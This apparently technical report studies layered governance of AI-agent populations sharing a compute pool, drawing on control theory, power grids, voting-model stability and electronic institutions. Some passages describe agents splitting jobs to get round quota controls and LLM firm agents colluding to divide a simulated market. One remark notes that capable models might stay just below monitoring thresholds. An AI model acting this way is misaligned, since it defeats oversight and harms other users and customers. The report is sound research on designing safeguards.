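Here *K* is 1 when safety is measured as plain distance, and *M* allows for a gap that grows briefly before it shrinks. If *M* = 1 and the initial gap is half a metre per second, the robot needs half a metre of room when λ = 2 and 5 metres when λ = 1.1. If λ is 1 or less, the theorem gives no guarantee. The guarantee can therefore hold without the fast layer being a hundred times faster, but the required margin grows without limit as the two rates approach each other.

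*Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate the minimum margin by which the planner must keep its path inside the true limits when the system's equations are linear. This margin is usually proportional to the strongest command the planner may give, so a planner that uses only gentler commands can go closer to those limits.

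The method was tested in a simulated maze with corridors at least 0.75 units wide and a planner that updates once a second. When the tracking layer updates twice a second, the margin is at most 0.23, which leaves a usable strip at least 0.29 wide in the middle of the narrowest corridor. With the same maze and planner, slowing the tracking layer to one update a second raises the margin to 0.83. That is wider than the narrowest corridor, so no permissible path exists.

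In this design, as the tracking layer became faster, the planner had to accept tighter limits on its commands, and twice a second turned out to be a reasonable compromise. The guarantee assumes that nothing disturbs the robot, and it ensures that the robot is within bounds at each of the planner's updates but not at every moment in between.

Matni and colleagues also report supporting evidence from a physical four-legged robot that had to place its feet on stepping stones. With safety constraints in both the planner and the fast layer, the robot missed no stones in 140 steps. It missed five with the constraints in the fast layer alone and six with them in the planner alone. These are small numbers from a single machine, but they suggest that both layers need safety constraints.

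The same calculation works for quotas. The pool can supply 100,800 processor-hours a week. If the faster layers let usage exceed the quotas by up to 5%, the committee can safely allocate only 96,000 hours instead of the current 100,000. A tighter review would reduce the excess, so the committee could safely allocate more.

The analogy is weakest in its assumption that the error stays within a known bound. Unlike a motor, agents can look for ways around their controller. Agents that discover how to split their jobs can double the overshoot from one week to the next, so a margin based on old records may be too small. The designer would need to keep measuring the error and set a larger margin than the records suggest.

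### How power grids keep their frequency

Power grids use layers of this kind. European grids run at 50 hertz (cycles per second). Generators have to produce what customers use at every moment, because the grid itself stores very little energy. If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. If the frequency falls far enough, equipment disconnects to protect itself, which can turn one failure into a blackout.

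Three kinds of reserve respond in turn. In continental Europe, the standard times by which they must be fully active are these:

| Reserve | Fully active within | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 30 seconds | Stops the fall in frequency |
| Secondary | 5 minutes | Brings the frequency back to 50 hertz |
| Tertiary | 12.5 minutes | Takes over from the secondary reserve |

The primary reserve is fast and simple. Each participating generator measures the frequency and raises its output in proportion to the drop, without waiting for instructions. Suppose the primary reserve totals 3,000 megawatts and is fully used when the frequency is 0.2 hertz too low. Its gain, or correction per unit of error, is then 15,000 megawatts per hertz. If a 1,500-megawatt station fails, the frequency settles about 0.1 hertz too low, at 49.9 hertz.

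The frequency stays below 50 hertz because the generators produce extra power only while it is low. Half of the primary reserve is also in use, so a second failure of more than 1,500 megawatts would exceed what remains. The secondary reserve solves both problems. A central controller for each area gradually changes the output of selected generators until the frequency is back at 50 hertz, which frees the primary reserve. Operators then call up the tertiary reserve to free the secondary one. Above these layers, Matni and colleagues place economic dispatch, which selects the power stations to run so as to minimize cost.

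The arrangement meets the conditions for time-scale separation fairly well. The primary response settles by itself, and the secondary controller moves slowly enough to react mainly to the settled frequency. If the secondary controller acted as fast as the primary response, it would add power for a drop that the primary reserve was already correcting, and the frequency could overshoot 50 hertz. The secondary reserve also couldn't do the job alone, because the frequency could reach a dangerous level long before the reserve was fully active.

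The grid is nested as well as layered. All connected countries share the primary response, so when a power station fails in Spain, generators in Poland raise their output within seconds. Each area's secondary controller also measures the flows across its borders, which show whether the imbalance began in that area. The area that lost the station then restores the balance, and its neighbours return to normal.

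A designer of a pool for AI agents could copy the handover between layers, in which a slower layer restores a fast layer's capacity after a shock so that it can absorb the next one. The pool's usage review lacks this, because nothing refills the spare hours it draws on during a surge. The rest of the grid's design is harder to copy because it relies on frequency, a single number that every generator can measure locally and that reflects the state of the whole grid. The share of processors in use could similarly signal a shortage of capacity, but there is no obvious equivalent for problems such as agents colluding or misusing data.

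### Pace layers and panarchy

Two well-known accounts apply similar ideas to whole societies and ecosystems. They describe patterns but give no equations for calculating a margin or a speed.

In *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999), the writer Stewart Brand divides a civilisation into six "pace layers", which from fastest to slowest are fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. He draws the fast layers at the top, whereas engineers put them at the bottom. In his account, the fast layers try things out and absorb shocks, while the slow ones preserve what has worked and constrain the rest. *When a sector goes too fast, it loses support*, a blog post from July 2026, quotes a passage in which he writes, "Fast learns, slow remembers." Trouble begins when one layer forces its pace on another. Brand's examples include commerce that exhausts forests and fisheries, and the Soviet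 state's attempt to run commerce and art by five-year plans.

The ecologist C. S. Holling developed panarchy with Lance Gunderson and others in the 2002 book *Panarchy*. Each layer grows, becomes rigid, collapses and reorganises in its own cycle. Layers affect one another in two main ways. In a "revolt", a small, fast event overwhelms a larger and slower layer, as when a ground fire climbs into the treetops and spreads through an entire forest. In "remembrance", a slower layer helps a faster one recover, as when seeds and surviving trees determine what grows back.

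Ando and Simon assume that the links between parts stay weak, whereas Holling expects their effect to change over time. A spark that does nothing in a young forest can destroy an old one full of dead wood. In the pool, a trick for splitting jobs might stay within one team for months and then spread to every team just when spare capacity has run out, forcing the committee to rewrite its rules in a hurry. Memory also matters after such a collapse. If a faulty update erased every quota, the committee could start from the charter's range of 50 to 150 hours.

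Both accounts are hard to test because they leave so much to the judgement of the person applying them. *When a sector goes too fast, it loses support* sorts the AI industry into layers, from prompts that change within days to energy production that takes decades. It argues that much of the public backlash against AI arises because investment is pushing data centres to move faster than the organisations and governments around them. That may be right, but the post would normally put data centres among the things that take decades, and it treats their present speed as a sign of trouble. Without the backlash, someone could just as easily have classed them as a layer that is meant to move within years. Panarchy has the same weakness, since it is easy to call a forest or a government rigid after it has collapsed.

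A fair test would define the layers, their normal speeds and the signs of rigidity before anything went wrong, then compare many systems that suffered similar shocks. Historians rarely have enough comparable civilisations for this. Software agents are easier to test because an experimenter can run the same population repeatedly, changing only one layer's speed, and see whether revolts become more common.

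## How slow should the upper layers be, and how many are too many?

A slow layer can govern well if the layer below it has settled by the time it acts. In a single-author preprint dated November 2026, McCaul works out how long the slow layer should wait and how many layers a large population needs, using a model in which the population votes at regular intervals on the conditions it lives under. In this model, longer intervals and additional layers both make the system steadier, within limits. The result for intervals depends on how the population responds to a decision, and it reverses in ordinary cases such as prices.

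### A vote that changes what the voters see

Suppose a computing pool switches processors on and off according to a forecast of its load, and its agents vote on the forecast. At each vote, the agents compare the actual load with the forecast, and the majority moves the forecast up or down by a fixed step. The new forecast applies until the next vote. When the forecast rises by ten processors, the pool switches on ten more, and the agents gradually find work for five of them.

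McCaul's model describes loops of this kind. The population sets a mandate θ (here the forecast) and observes a state *x* (here the load), both counted as departures from their normal levels. Between votes, the state moves towards *s*θ, where *s* is 0.5 in the example. After a time τ, about 37% of the original gap remains. After a whole interval *T*, the remaining fraction is *r* = e^(−*T*/τ), so the new state is

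*x*′ = *rx* + (1 − *r*)*s*θ

The voters compare this state with *b*θ, the level that the mandate led them to expect. If the mandate is a forecast, *b* is 1. The mismatch is *e* = *x*′ − *b*θ, and the next mandate is

θ′ = θ + α × verdict

The verdict is +1 if most voters want an increase and −1 if most want a decrease, and α is the step size. The gain *K* is the average change in the mandate per unit of mismatch when the mismatch is small.

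In this model the gain grows with the number of voters, each of whom leans only slightly towards the right answer. If each has a 52% chance of voting for a needed increase, a majority of 101 voters will support it about 66% of the time, and a majority of 2,501 about 98% of the time. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of voters *N*, while the random variation in the count grows only as √*N*, so the lead relative to that variation grows as √*N*. The Condorcet jury theorem, which holds that large juries are more often right than small ones, relies on the same statistics.

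A more reliable verdict sounds like an improvement. But the mandate moves by a full step however narrow the majority is, so a large population responds to a tiny error almost as strongly as to a large one. If β measures how sharply a single voter responds to the mismatch, the gain is approximately

*K* ≈ αβ√(2*N*/π)

Four times as many voters therefore produce twice the gain.

### How long to wait between votes

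If the gain is too high, each vote overshoots and the next one reverses it. The threshold follows from a mandate that alternates between +Θ and −Θ. By the end of each interval, the state has followed the mandate only as far as *d*Θ, where *d* = *s*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*). The mismatch is then (*b* − *d*)Θ in size, and reversing the mandate takes a change of 2Θ. The alternation just sustains itself when the gain equals

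*K*_c = 2/(*b* − *d*) = 2(1 + *r*) / [(1 + *r*)*b* − (1 − *r*)*s*]

Below this critical gain, disturbances die away. In McCaul's main example, with *T* = τ, *b* = 1.2, *s* = 0.4, α = 0.35 and β = 0.6, the critical gain is 1.97. A population of 51 has a gain of about 1.20 and settles. A population of 249 has a gain of about 2.65, and its mandate keeps reversing at every vote. The smallest odd population size that cycles is 139.

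A longer interval raises the critical gain because the state gets closer to what people expected from the mandate, leaving a smaller mismatch to drive the next reversal. For the forecast, with *b* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, lengthening the interval from τ to 3τ raises the critical gain from about 2.6 to 3.65. Since the gain grows as √*N*, the largest stable population grows by the square of the ratio of these two critical gains, a factor of 1.97. With the same α and β as before, it rises from about 240 to about 475.

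Lengthening the interval further achieves little, because the critical gain for the forecast always stays below 4, which corresponds to about 570 voters. A pool of 1,000 agents with the same α and β would have a gain of 5.3 and would cycle at any interval. Long intervals also harm members if they cannot leave a badly run centre in the meantime.

#### What the threshold depends on

The gain grows with √*N* because of majority voting, not size itself. If the forecast moved in proportion to the average vote, a narrow majority would move it only slightly, and the gain would be αβ, or 0.21, for any number of voters. For the pool, using the average vote would be a much simpler fix than waiting longer.

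A supermajority rule has the opposite effect. In a large electorate, a small error almost never produces a two-thirds majority, so the gain falls towards zero. The two-thirds rule in the pool's charter therefore protects the pool from swinging back and forth, but also leaves small faults uncorrected.

Agents that run on the same language model may vote alike, but this does not cap the gain. If all the voters copy a common signal half the time and decide independently the rest of the time, the gain is roughly half as large and still grows as √*N*. The gain stops growing if a single voter outweighs all the others combined.

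These results describe the average verdict. A single real vote always returns +1 or −1, so the mandate moves by a full step each time and never settles, even with 51 voters. McCaul also simulated sampled votes, averaging several independent votes before each change of mandate. Cycling begins where the formula predicts when many votes are averaged, but the transition is blurred when there are few.

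Just above the threshold the swings are small, and their size grows with the square root of the excess population. An operator may therefore have some warning, but random votes also cause variation in a stable system, so variation alone is a poor indicator. McCaul proposes measuring how strongly the mandate responds to a mismatch and how quickly the state relaxes, then dividing the measured gain by the critical gain. A ratio near 1 would mean the system is close to the threshold. In the preprint, McCaul leaves tests on real data to later work.

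### A price for processors

Not every layer of the pool becomes steadier when it works more slowly. Suppose the usage review sets a price for processors instead of restricting agents. The following calculation is original to this report.

Let *q* be the demand in excess of the pool's 600 processors, and let *p* be how far the price is above the level at which demand would just fill the pool. In the long run, each extra unit of price lowers demand by *s*. Demand approaches its new level with the same relaxation time τ as before, and each review raises the price by *g* times the excess it observes:

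*q*′ = *rq* − (1 − *r*)*sp*

*p*′ = *p* + *gq*′

To find out whether a disturbance dies away, suppose that each review multiplies both *q* and *p* by the same factor λ. Substituting this into the two equations gives

λ² − [1 + *r* − *gs*(1 − *r*)]λ + *r* = 0

The disturbance dies away if both solutions are smaller than 1 in size. Their product is *r*, which is less than 1, and λ = 1 is never a solution when *gs* is positive. Stability can therefore fail only when one solution passes −1, which means that the price overshoots by a larger amount each time. Setting λ = −1 gives the limit, so the price is stable if

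*gs* < 2(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)

The product *gs* compares the correction with the error. If it is 1, the price change will remove exactly the observed excess once demand has fully adjusted. If it is 3, the change is three times too large. The limit falls as the interval grows, whereas the critical gain for the forecast rises:

| Interval between decisions | Critical gain for the forecast | Limit on *gs* for the price |
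|---|---|---|
| 0.1τ | 2.05 | 40 |
| τ | 2.60 | 4.33 |
| 3τ | 3.65 | 2.21 |
| 10τ | 4.00 | 2.00 |

For example, suppose each extra credit on the price reduces demand by 50 processors, and each review adds 0.06 credits to the price per processor of excess demand, so that *gs* = 3. The price starts at the right level, and a brief surge leaves demand 40 processors too high. With a review every τ, the excess at successive reviews is 40, −61, 18, 13, −13 and 2. With a review every 3τ, it is 40, −112, 200 and −354, at which point more than half the pool would be idle.

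The two models give opposite results because the population responds in opposite directions. When the forecast goes up, the load follows and partly confirms it, so waiting lets the load catch up and makes the next correction smaller. When the price goes up, demand falls, which is a reason to lower the price at the next review. The next correction is larger after a longer wait because demand has had time to fall fully. McCaul's formula covers both cases, since setting *b* to 0 and reversing the sign of *s* turns the critical gain for the vote into the limit for the price.

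Time-scale separation alone therefore does not prevent overcorrection. Even if reviews are so far apart that demand settles completely between them, a price rule with *gs* = 3 turns every error into one twice as large in the opposite direction.

More frequent reviews do not always make the price settle faster. If the price swings back and forth as it settles, the swings shrink by about 39% in each period τ, whether the review acts once or ten times in that period. The advantage of short intervals also depends on fresh data. If each price uses the reading from one review earlier, the product of the two solutions becomes *r* + *gs*(1 − *r*), and the price is stable only when *gs* is below 1, whatever the interval. The pool's own review takes only seconds, so its data would be nearly fresh, but the stricter limit would apply to a committee that works from last month's report.

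Keeping *gs* below 1 is safe in both versions at any interval. The designer could then choose the interval based on other factors, such as how much harm an uncorrected surge does or how long teams need a predictable price. But *s* depends on the agents and may change when their owners update them. If the agents became twice as sensitive to price, *gs* would double without any change to the rule, so it would be sensible to start with *gs* well below 1.

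### What extra layers do to a correction

A population can add layers between its votes and the mandate instead of waiting longer. McCaul distinguishes two ways to do this, only one of which keeps up with a growing population.

In repeated majority voting, voters form small blocks, each block reports its majority, and a majority of the blocks decides. A block of three multiplies a small lean among its voters by 1.5. Nine voters in three blocks of three therefore multiply it by 2.25, while the same nine in a single vote multiply it by 2.46. The blocks amplify the lean less because each one reports only which side won, not the margin. With large blocks, each additional round reduces the amplification by about a fifth for the same total number of voters.

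McCaul simulated this by adding rounds of three on top of an initial vote in blocks. Cycling began at a population of 139 with a single vote, and at 183, 243 and 351 with two, three and four rounds. The gain still increases without limit as the population grows, so adding rounds only raises the population at which cycling begins. It also makes the outcome less representative, because eight of 27 voters can win a three-round vote if they are in the right blocks.

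Fixed damping works differently. After a single vote by the whole population, each additional layer passes on only a fraction *a* of the correction it receives, whatever the population size. With *L* layers, counting the vote as the first, the gain falls to *K* × *a*^(*L* − 1). The system is stable when this is below the critical gain, which requires

*L* − 1 > log(*K*/*K*_c) / log(1/*a*)

Because *K* grows as √*N*, the depth needed grows with the logarithm of *N*. Applying the formula to McCaul's main example, with each layer passing on 80%, gives these depths:

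| Voters | Gain of a single vote | Layers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 301 | 2.91 | 3 |
| 1,001 | 5.30 | 6 |
| 10,001 | 16.8 | 11 |

Each tenfold increase in the population adds about five layers. Economists had already derived that the number of layers in an organisation grows with the logarithm of its size, because each part can process only so much information. McCaul derives the same logarithmic growth from stability.

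However, the calculation does not show that a large population needs many layers. With three layers (the vote and two more that each pass on 80%), the correction falls to 64% of its original size. Reducing the step α from 0.35 to about 0.22 would have the same effect without the extra layers. The formula gives the depth needed if layers are the only source of damping and each removes a fixed fraction. A designer who can change the step directly should have another reason for adding a layer.

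### When a correction arrives too late

Each layer also adds delay. If a layer needs a full interval to pass on a correction, and a correction is useless unless it reaches the top within four intervals, then five layers are too many, however strong the signal is. In McCaul's example with 301 voters, one or two layers leave the mandate cycling, three or four work, and five make it stable but impossible to correct in time. If layers cost money to maintain, three are better than four.

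A large enough population can leave no workable number of layers. With the same damping and deadline, four layers can stabilise at most about 527 voters. A population of 1,001 needs six layers, which would miss the deadline. The designer would have to speed up the layers, extend the deadline or find another way to reduce the gain.

A correction can also reach the top in time but be too weak to matter. McCaul gives an example with four layers and a deadline of eight intervals. Each link between layers passes on 80% of the signal, and each layer takes up half of its new input at every step. The vote sends a signal of 0.65, and the top has to receive at least 0.1. If a step takes one interval, the formula gives a signal of 0.21 at the top by the deadline. If a step takes 1.6 intervals, the signal is only 0.06, which is too weak, and if it takes 2.5 intervals, nothing arrives in time. Since small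 errors produce weak verdicts, a deep or slow hierarchy corrects only the larger errors in time.

The workable range comes from two tests that make different assumptions about time. McCaul's stability test assumes that the additional layers act instantly, whereas the deadline test gives each a full interval. In another version of the model, which puts the delay inside the feedback loop, cycling with 10,000 voters stops at nine layers and does not return at any depth up to 36. This suggests that delay need not destabilise a deep hierarchy, but each layer in the example also weakens the signal. In the price calculation, where nothing weakens the signal, old data made the limit stricter.

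### What local rules cannot correct

Having too few layers can leave a system unable to correct large-scale disturbances, a problem unrelated to gain. *Coherence in Large-Scale Networks* (2011) analyses networks, including formations of vehicles, in which each member responds only to its neighbours. In a long line, this local feedback controls small disturbances well but cannot control those that extend along the whole line. If a line of 1,000 vehicles stretches by 100 metres, for example, the average gap grows by only about 10 centimetres, which drivers may overlook. Correcting such a disturbance takes feedback from the line as a whole, which an upper layer could provide.

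Local feedback can be enough in networks with more dimensions, because each member has neighbours in more directions. In vehicle formations, it can be enough in three or more dimensions if each vehicle knows its own speed, and in five or more if each vehicle knows only its speed relative to its neighbours. Agents that hand work along a chain resemble a line of vehicles, so a layer that monitors the whole chain may be worth adding even if every link seems to work well. The case for such a layer is weaker where each agent checks its work against many others.

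### What happens when only the timing changes

In *Timing Configurations Affect the Macro-Properties of Multi-Scale Feedback Systems*, Mellodge, Diaconescu and Di Felice (2021) simulated a hierarchy of linked oscillators and a hierarchy of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by simple rules. Changing the timing significantly changed each system's overall behaviour. Quite different combinations of timings could also produce the same behaviour, so a designer may have several workable schedules to choose from.

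In *Exogenous coordination in multi-scale systems* (2021), the same researchers, Diaconescu, Di Felice and Mellodge, studied a task closer to governance. They simulated layers that allocate tasks by collecting information from below and sending instructions back down. They varied the coordination strategy and its internal timing, and compared how many resources the system used and how well it converged on the desired allocation. Both measures matter for a pool of agents, because a layer that reports more often also uses more of the resources it is supposed to manage.

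A follow-up, *The value of information in multi-scale feedback systems* (Di Felice, Diaconescu and colleagues, 2025), compared two hierarchies of oscillators, each with four at the bottom. In one, a single upper oscillator averaged all four. In the other, two intermediate oscillators each averaged a pair and passed the result to the top. The two-layer version synchronised much faster than the three-layer one, but both behaved identically once synchronised. The comparison used one run of each design, with settings chosen so that both would synchronise, so it shows the delay from an extra layer but can't show when one would be needed.

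Another of their models involves a tradeoff between accuracy and speed. A group of up to 30 agents estimates what share of its surroundings belongs to a task. If the estimate is too low, the share keeps growing until the next estimate, and if it is too high, the share keeps shrinking. The surroundings collapse when the share reaches 10% or 90%. Larger groups take longer to agree on an estimate.

Groups of fewer than 15 agents, each with a moderate number of observations, survived for the full 5,000 steps. Larger groups judged the share at least as accurately but collapsed sooner, because the task had changed too much by the time they agreed. McCaul's large populations fail for a different reason, which is that they correct too strongly.

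The group could also survive with very poor judgement. In one variant, it adopted the opinion of a randomly chosen agent after a single step. When each agent had few observations, these opinions jumped between extremes and were less accurate than random guesses. But the errors reversed so quickly that they cancelled out, and the share stayed near its starting value of 60%. Di Felice and colleagues caution that such stability may quickly end in collapse if conditions change.

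Their simulation of 100 robots instead supports slower observation. The robots had to spread themselves over four rooms in proportion to the number of objects in each. Robots that received exact, current counts did worse than robots that estimated the numbers from what they had sensed over the previous 100 steps. Robots take time to move between rooms, so those with exact counts probably overreacted to shortages that others were already on their way to fix. Robots with a memory of only ten steps also did worse than those with a memory of 100. For the pool, this suggests that the usage review could keep acting every ten minutes but base its decisions on average usage over a longer period.

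## Which tasks belong to which layer, and how are the layers connected?

A usage review that averages over an hour will not overreact to brief surges, but it can't stop an agent that deletes a shared file in one second. Designers therefore have to decide what each layer is for before they choose its speed. Computer scientists were working on this in the 1990s, when they began to write institutions as software.

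### Institutions as software

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 1995, when Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed "social laws", constraints that a designer imposes on every agent to prevent coordination failures. Electronic institutions followed from about 2001. Each combines a machine-readable list of the roles agents may take, the messages they may send in each role and the order of the steps with a program that admits agents and applies the rules. In an electronic auction, for example, an agent that enters as a buyer could bid but not close the sale. The designer doesn't need to know how the agents work inside, so the approach also suits language models from different companies. The main difficulty is monitoring, because the program can only punish violations it can detect, and in an open system it has records of only part of what the agents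 do.

In 2012, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis applied this approach to Ostrom's design principles. According to Ghoroghi, they showed that programmers can state the principles as formal axioms and run them in an electronic institution. For example, to make penalties rise with the offence, the institution needs a stored count of each agent's violations, a rule that raises the count after each new violation, and a rule that assigns a penalty to each count. This works for the first six principles. The right to organise and nesting are harder to program because they describe how institutions relate to one another, and no single procedure carries them out.

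*Holonic institutions for multi-scale polycentric self-governance* (Diaconescu and Pitt, 2015) proposes a nested structure built from holons, units that are each both a whole and a part of something larger. Its case study is energy distribution. In such a system, a neighbourhood with solar panels could be a holon. It would be an institution for its households, with its own rules for sharing power, and a single member of the wider grid, buying and selling power within the grid's limits.

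The pool of processors could use the same structure. If its 1,000 agents belonged to 40 teams of 25, each team could receive a joint quota of 2,500 processor-hours a week and divide it as it liked. An agent with a legitimate 200-hour job could then get the hours from its own team without asking the committee, which would deal with 40 teams instead of 1,000 agents. But the committee would no longer know whether a team shared its hours fairly.

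### Blocking a violation or punishing it

The pool's request check blocks violations (regimentation), while its usage review detects and punishes them (enforcement). Punishment works badly against fast, irreversible actions. An agent can send a payment between two reviews, and cutting its quota afterwards does not recover the money.

Blocking has a cost too, because a check sometimes stops legitimate actions. Suppose that a flagged action is a real violation with probability *q*. Let *H* be the harm that slower layers could not undo, and *C* the cost of stopping a legitimate action. Blocking then has the lower expected cost when

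*qH* > (1 − *q*)*C*

If deleting shared data would destroy 1,000 hours of work and a wrongful block wastes one hour, the check should block even if only one flagged deletion in 500 is a real violation. If a job slightly over the limit does one hour's worth of harm and a wrongful block wastes five, the check should block only if more than 83% of flagged jobs are real violations. A missed violation does more harm when the action is irreversible, and also when the next review is far away, because the harm can grow in the meantime. This comparison leaves out deterrence, which is a further reason to punish violations if agents respond to punishment.

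Ghoroghi works through an invented event in an office building that uses both methods. A program called the verifier checks every command before it reaches the cooling equipment, using a model of how the building heats up. At 13:20 on a summer day, the electricity grid's agent asks the building to use 120 kilowatts less between 14:00 and 16:00, and to answer within 60 seconds. The building's operating agent offers a cut of 150 kilowatts, for which it would be paid more. The model predicts that the top floor would reach 27.5 degrees under this plan. The verifier adds its declared error of 1 degree and refuses the plan, because 28.5 degrees would exceed the building's absolute limit of 28.

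The operating agent receives the refusal and the reasons for it 19 seconds after the request. It then proposes to cool the building in advance and save only 120 kilowatts. The predicted temperature falls to 26.9 degrees, or 27.9 with the error added, and the verifier accepts the new plan 47 seconds after the request.

The second plan passes by a tenth of a degree. With a declared error of 1.2 degrees, the verifier would have refused that plan too, and Ghoroghi concedes that real models of this kind commonly have larger errors. A layer that blocks actions therefore needs a model that is both fast and accurate, or it will refuse many harmless plans.

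In the same building, the carbon limit is enforced by audit. A single event produces little carbon, and forecasts of its emissions are uncertain, so the audit compares metered emissions with the allowance afterwards and penalises persistent excess. Ghoroghi reserves blocking for cases where the harm is immediate, the people harmed can't renegotiate, and the verifier can finish its check in time.

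### Penalties and prompts in a market experiment

Some violations, such as collusion between firms, become visible only over many actions, so a check on single actions can't block them. A firm that makes 80 units of one product and 5 of another may be colluding, or it may be better at making the first.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested penalties for collusion in a simulated market. Two agents each ran a firm, and both firms could make the same two products. In every round, each agent chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents could not message each other, but they could see past prices and market shares. In an earlier study of this kind of market, agents divided the products between them, so that each firm nearly monopolised one.

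The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the agents were only told to maximise long-run profit. In the second, the prompt also prohibited them from colluding, dividing the market or restricting output, and warned them that somebody might be monitoring their decisions. The third used a governance graph, a public file that lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can then be warned, fined and suspended.

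Two programs apply the graph. The Oracle checks for signs of collusion using fixed thresholds and no language model. The Controller moves firms between states, but only along paths in the file, and it records every move in a log that nobody can edit. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. Firms that compete properly for two rounds can earn credits that reduce their fines. Of these measures, only suspension blocks an agent's choices, by setting output to zero.

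Each condition had 90 runs. The researchers rated collusion in each run from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe):

| Condition | Mean rating | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The graph lowered the mean rating in all six combinations of models, three with the same model in both firms and three with different models. The ban in the prompt had no reliable effect. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the mean rating was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93), although each figure comes from only 15 runs.

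This is good evidence that enforced penalties changed these agents' behaviour, but weaker evidence that customers were better off. The rating depends on how much each firm specialises and how concentrated each product's sales are, and the Oracle penalises both. Two firms that each made a little of everything could keep prices high and still get a low rating. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines probably account for some of that. The agents also kept breaking the rules, with at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 governed runs. These models all date from 2025, and more capable ones might learn to stay just below the thresholds.

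The paper also gives a condition under which penalties should deter a firm that cares only about profit:

*pS* ≥ Δπ

Here *p* is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty within the monitoring period, *S* is the expected penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding for one round. Slower monitoring requires heavier penalties because the firms collect the extra profit in every round of the monitoring period. If collusion earns an extra $300 a round and the chance of a penalty is 50%, a penalty of $600 is enough with one-round monitoring, but with a five-round period it has to be $3,000. In the experiment, the first warning or penalty took effect after about five rounds on average.

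The file stayed fixed throughout each run, so the experiment tested a single layer of enforcement. It can't show what a slower layer that adjusts the fines would add.

### How hard each rule should be to amend

Ghoroghi treats entrenchment as a design choice and argues that earlier frameworks for electronic institutions can represent it but give no theory of which rules to entrench or how strongly.

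The office building's temperature rules have two tiers. The normal comfort range of 21 to 26 degrees is an ordinary rule. The tenants' agent may raise its upper limit by one degree for an event that pays compensation, if it logs the change. The 28-degree ceiling is entrenched, so changing it requires notice, the consent of every class of party and human approval. The ceiling protects people who have no part in the negotiation, including those especially sensitive to heat. If it were easy to amend, the negotiating agents could trade away that protection for a payment.

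Ghoroghi also uses the argument in Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people who disagree about a particular outcome may still agree on a general rule if they don't know which side of later disputes they will be on. This suggests settling the entrenched rules early, before teams know how each rule will affect them.

The way a layer applies a rule doesn't have to depend on how hard the rule is to change. The building's carbon limit is hard to change but enforced by audit, while the pool's limit of 20 processors per request is easy to change but blocks any request that exceeds it.

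Ghoroghi leaves open how to sort rules into tiers. One rough test is to compare the harm from changing a rule too easily with the harm from being stuck with a bad one. By this test, the pool's ceiling of 150 hours per agent is too hard to change. The committee needs at most a week to lower a quota it set too high, but raising a ceiling that is too low can take fourteen months.

Ghoroghi wants designers to keep institutions under version control, with a record of every amendment, because a silent change to the software would defeat entrenchment. A record exposes an unauthorised change only after it has been made, so the software should also reject any change to the charter that lacks the required approval.

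### Four layers or seven principles

Fernandez (2026), in *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems*, proposes a division of tasks based on how much each layer observes. Fernandez tested each layer's contribution by removing it in 20 simulated trials:

| Layer | Acts on | Task | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic boundary | Each request | Decides and acts in one indivisible step | This guarantee failed in 1 of 20 trials |
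| Enforcement | Each request | Checks the request against the agent's history | Restricted requests passed in all 20 |
| Behaviour monitor | Each window of requests | Estimates how far behaviour has drifted | Drift went undetected in all 20 |
| Allocator | Each epoch, made up of several windows | Divides access among agents and their owners | Allocation was unfair in all 20 |

When checking and acting are separate steps, two agents that ask for the last 20 free processors at the same moment could both pass the check before either takes them. The first layer prevents this.

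The allocator deals with owners who register many agents to get a larger share. In one simulation, one owner controlled eight of twelve agents and received 67% of the access when the rule treated all agents equally. When each of the three owners had an equal quota, that owner received 33%, however many agents it added. The first figure is eight divided by twelve, so this result doesn't depend on the details of the simulation. But per-owner quotas require reliable records of who owns which agent, which are harder to keep when there are many owners.

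Fernandez also claims that the structure is irreducible, meaning that no smaller set of layers can give the same four guarantees. The proof removes each of the four layers in turn and shows that a guarantee fails. It considers only subsets of these layers, so it doesn't rule out a different three-layer design, such as one in which a single program both checks an agent's history and acts in one indivisible step. Some guarantees are also partly defined by the mechanism that provides them. One includes the behaviour monitor's drift estimate, so removing the monitor breaks it almost by definition. The proof also assumes that each layer has finite memory, that layers exchange only short summaries, and that the agents and their owners stay the same.

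The trials also give little support for the first layer, although one test scenario targeted its guarantee. Fernandez replies that the enforcement layer made the same decisions under the tested workload but still relies on the atomic boundary for its formal guarantee. The proposal is most useful as a list of four tasks, which a designer could divide among fewer programs. All four tasks concern applying rules, so a system built this way would still need someone to decide who may change those rules.

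Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, starts from social science and derives seven principles for populations of agents:

- Members who benefit from shared goods also contribute to them.
- Those with authority are accountable, and others can challenge their decisions.
- Tasks that need different standards of judgement are kept separate.
- Judgements draw on diverse and independent sources.
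- The institution encourages criticism and corrects its errors.
- People set the purposes and acceptable risks, and agents choose how to pursue them.
- The institution monitors the effects of its rules and revises them.

The principles help to decide which tasks to keep apart, though they do not specify layers or speeds. In the pool, whether an agent broke a limit is a question of fact, but the number of hours its team deserves depends on priorities. A committee that decided both might be quicker to find violations by teams whose work it values less. This is a reason to have the usage review decide on violations and the committee allocate hours.

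If the committee uses agents as advisers, their independence matters, because agreement among advisers that run on the same model is weak evidence that they are right. For scientific reviewing, Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and model families, and recording their verdicts before they see one another's.

Törnberg offers the principles as propositions to test. Törnberg also designed and runs MoltJournal, a scientific journal for research agents that implements five of the principles. The article presents the journal as an illustration and reports no results from it.

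### Summaries, limits and escalation

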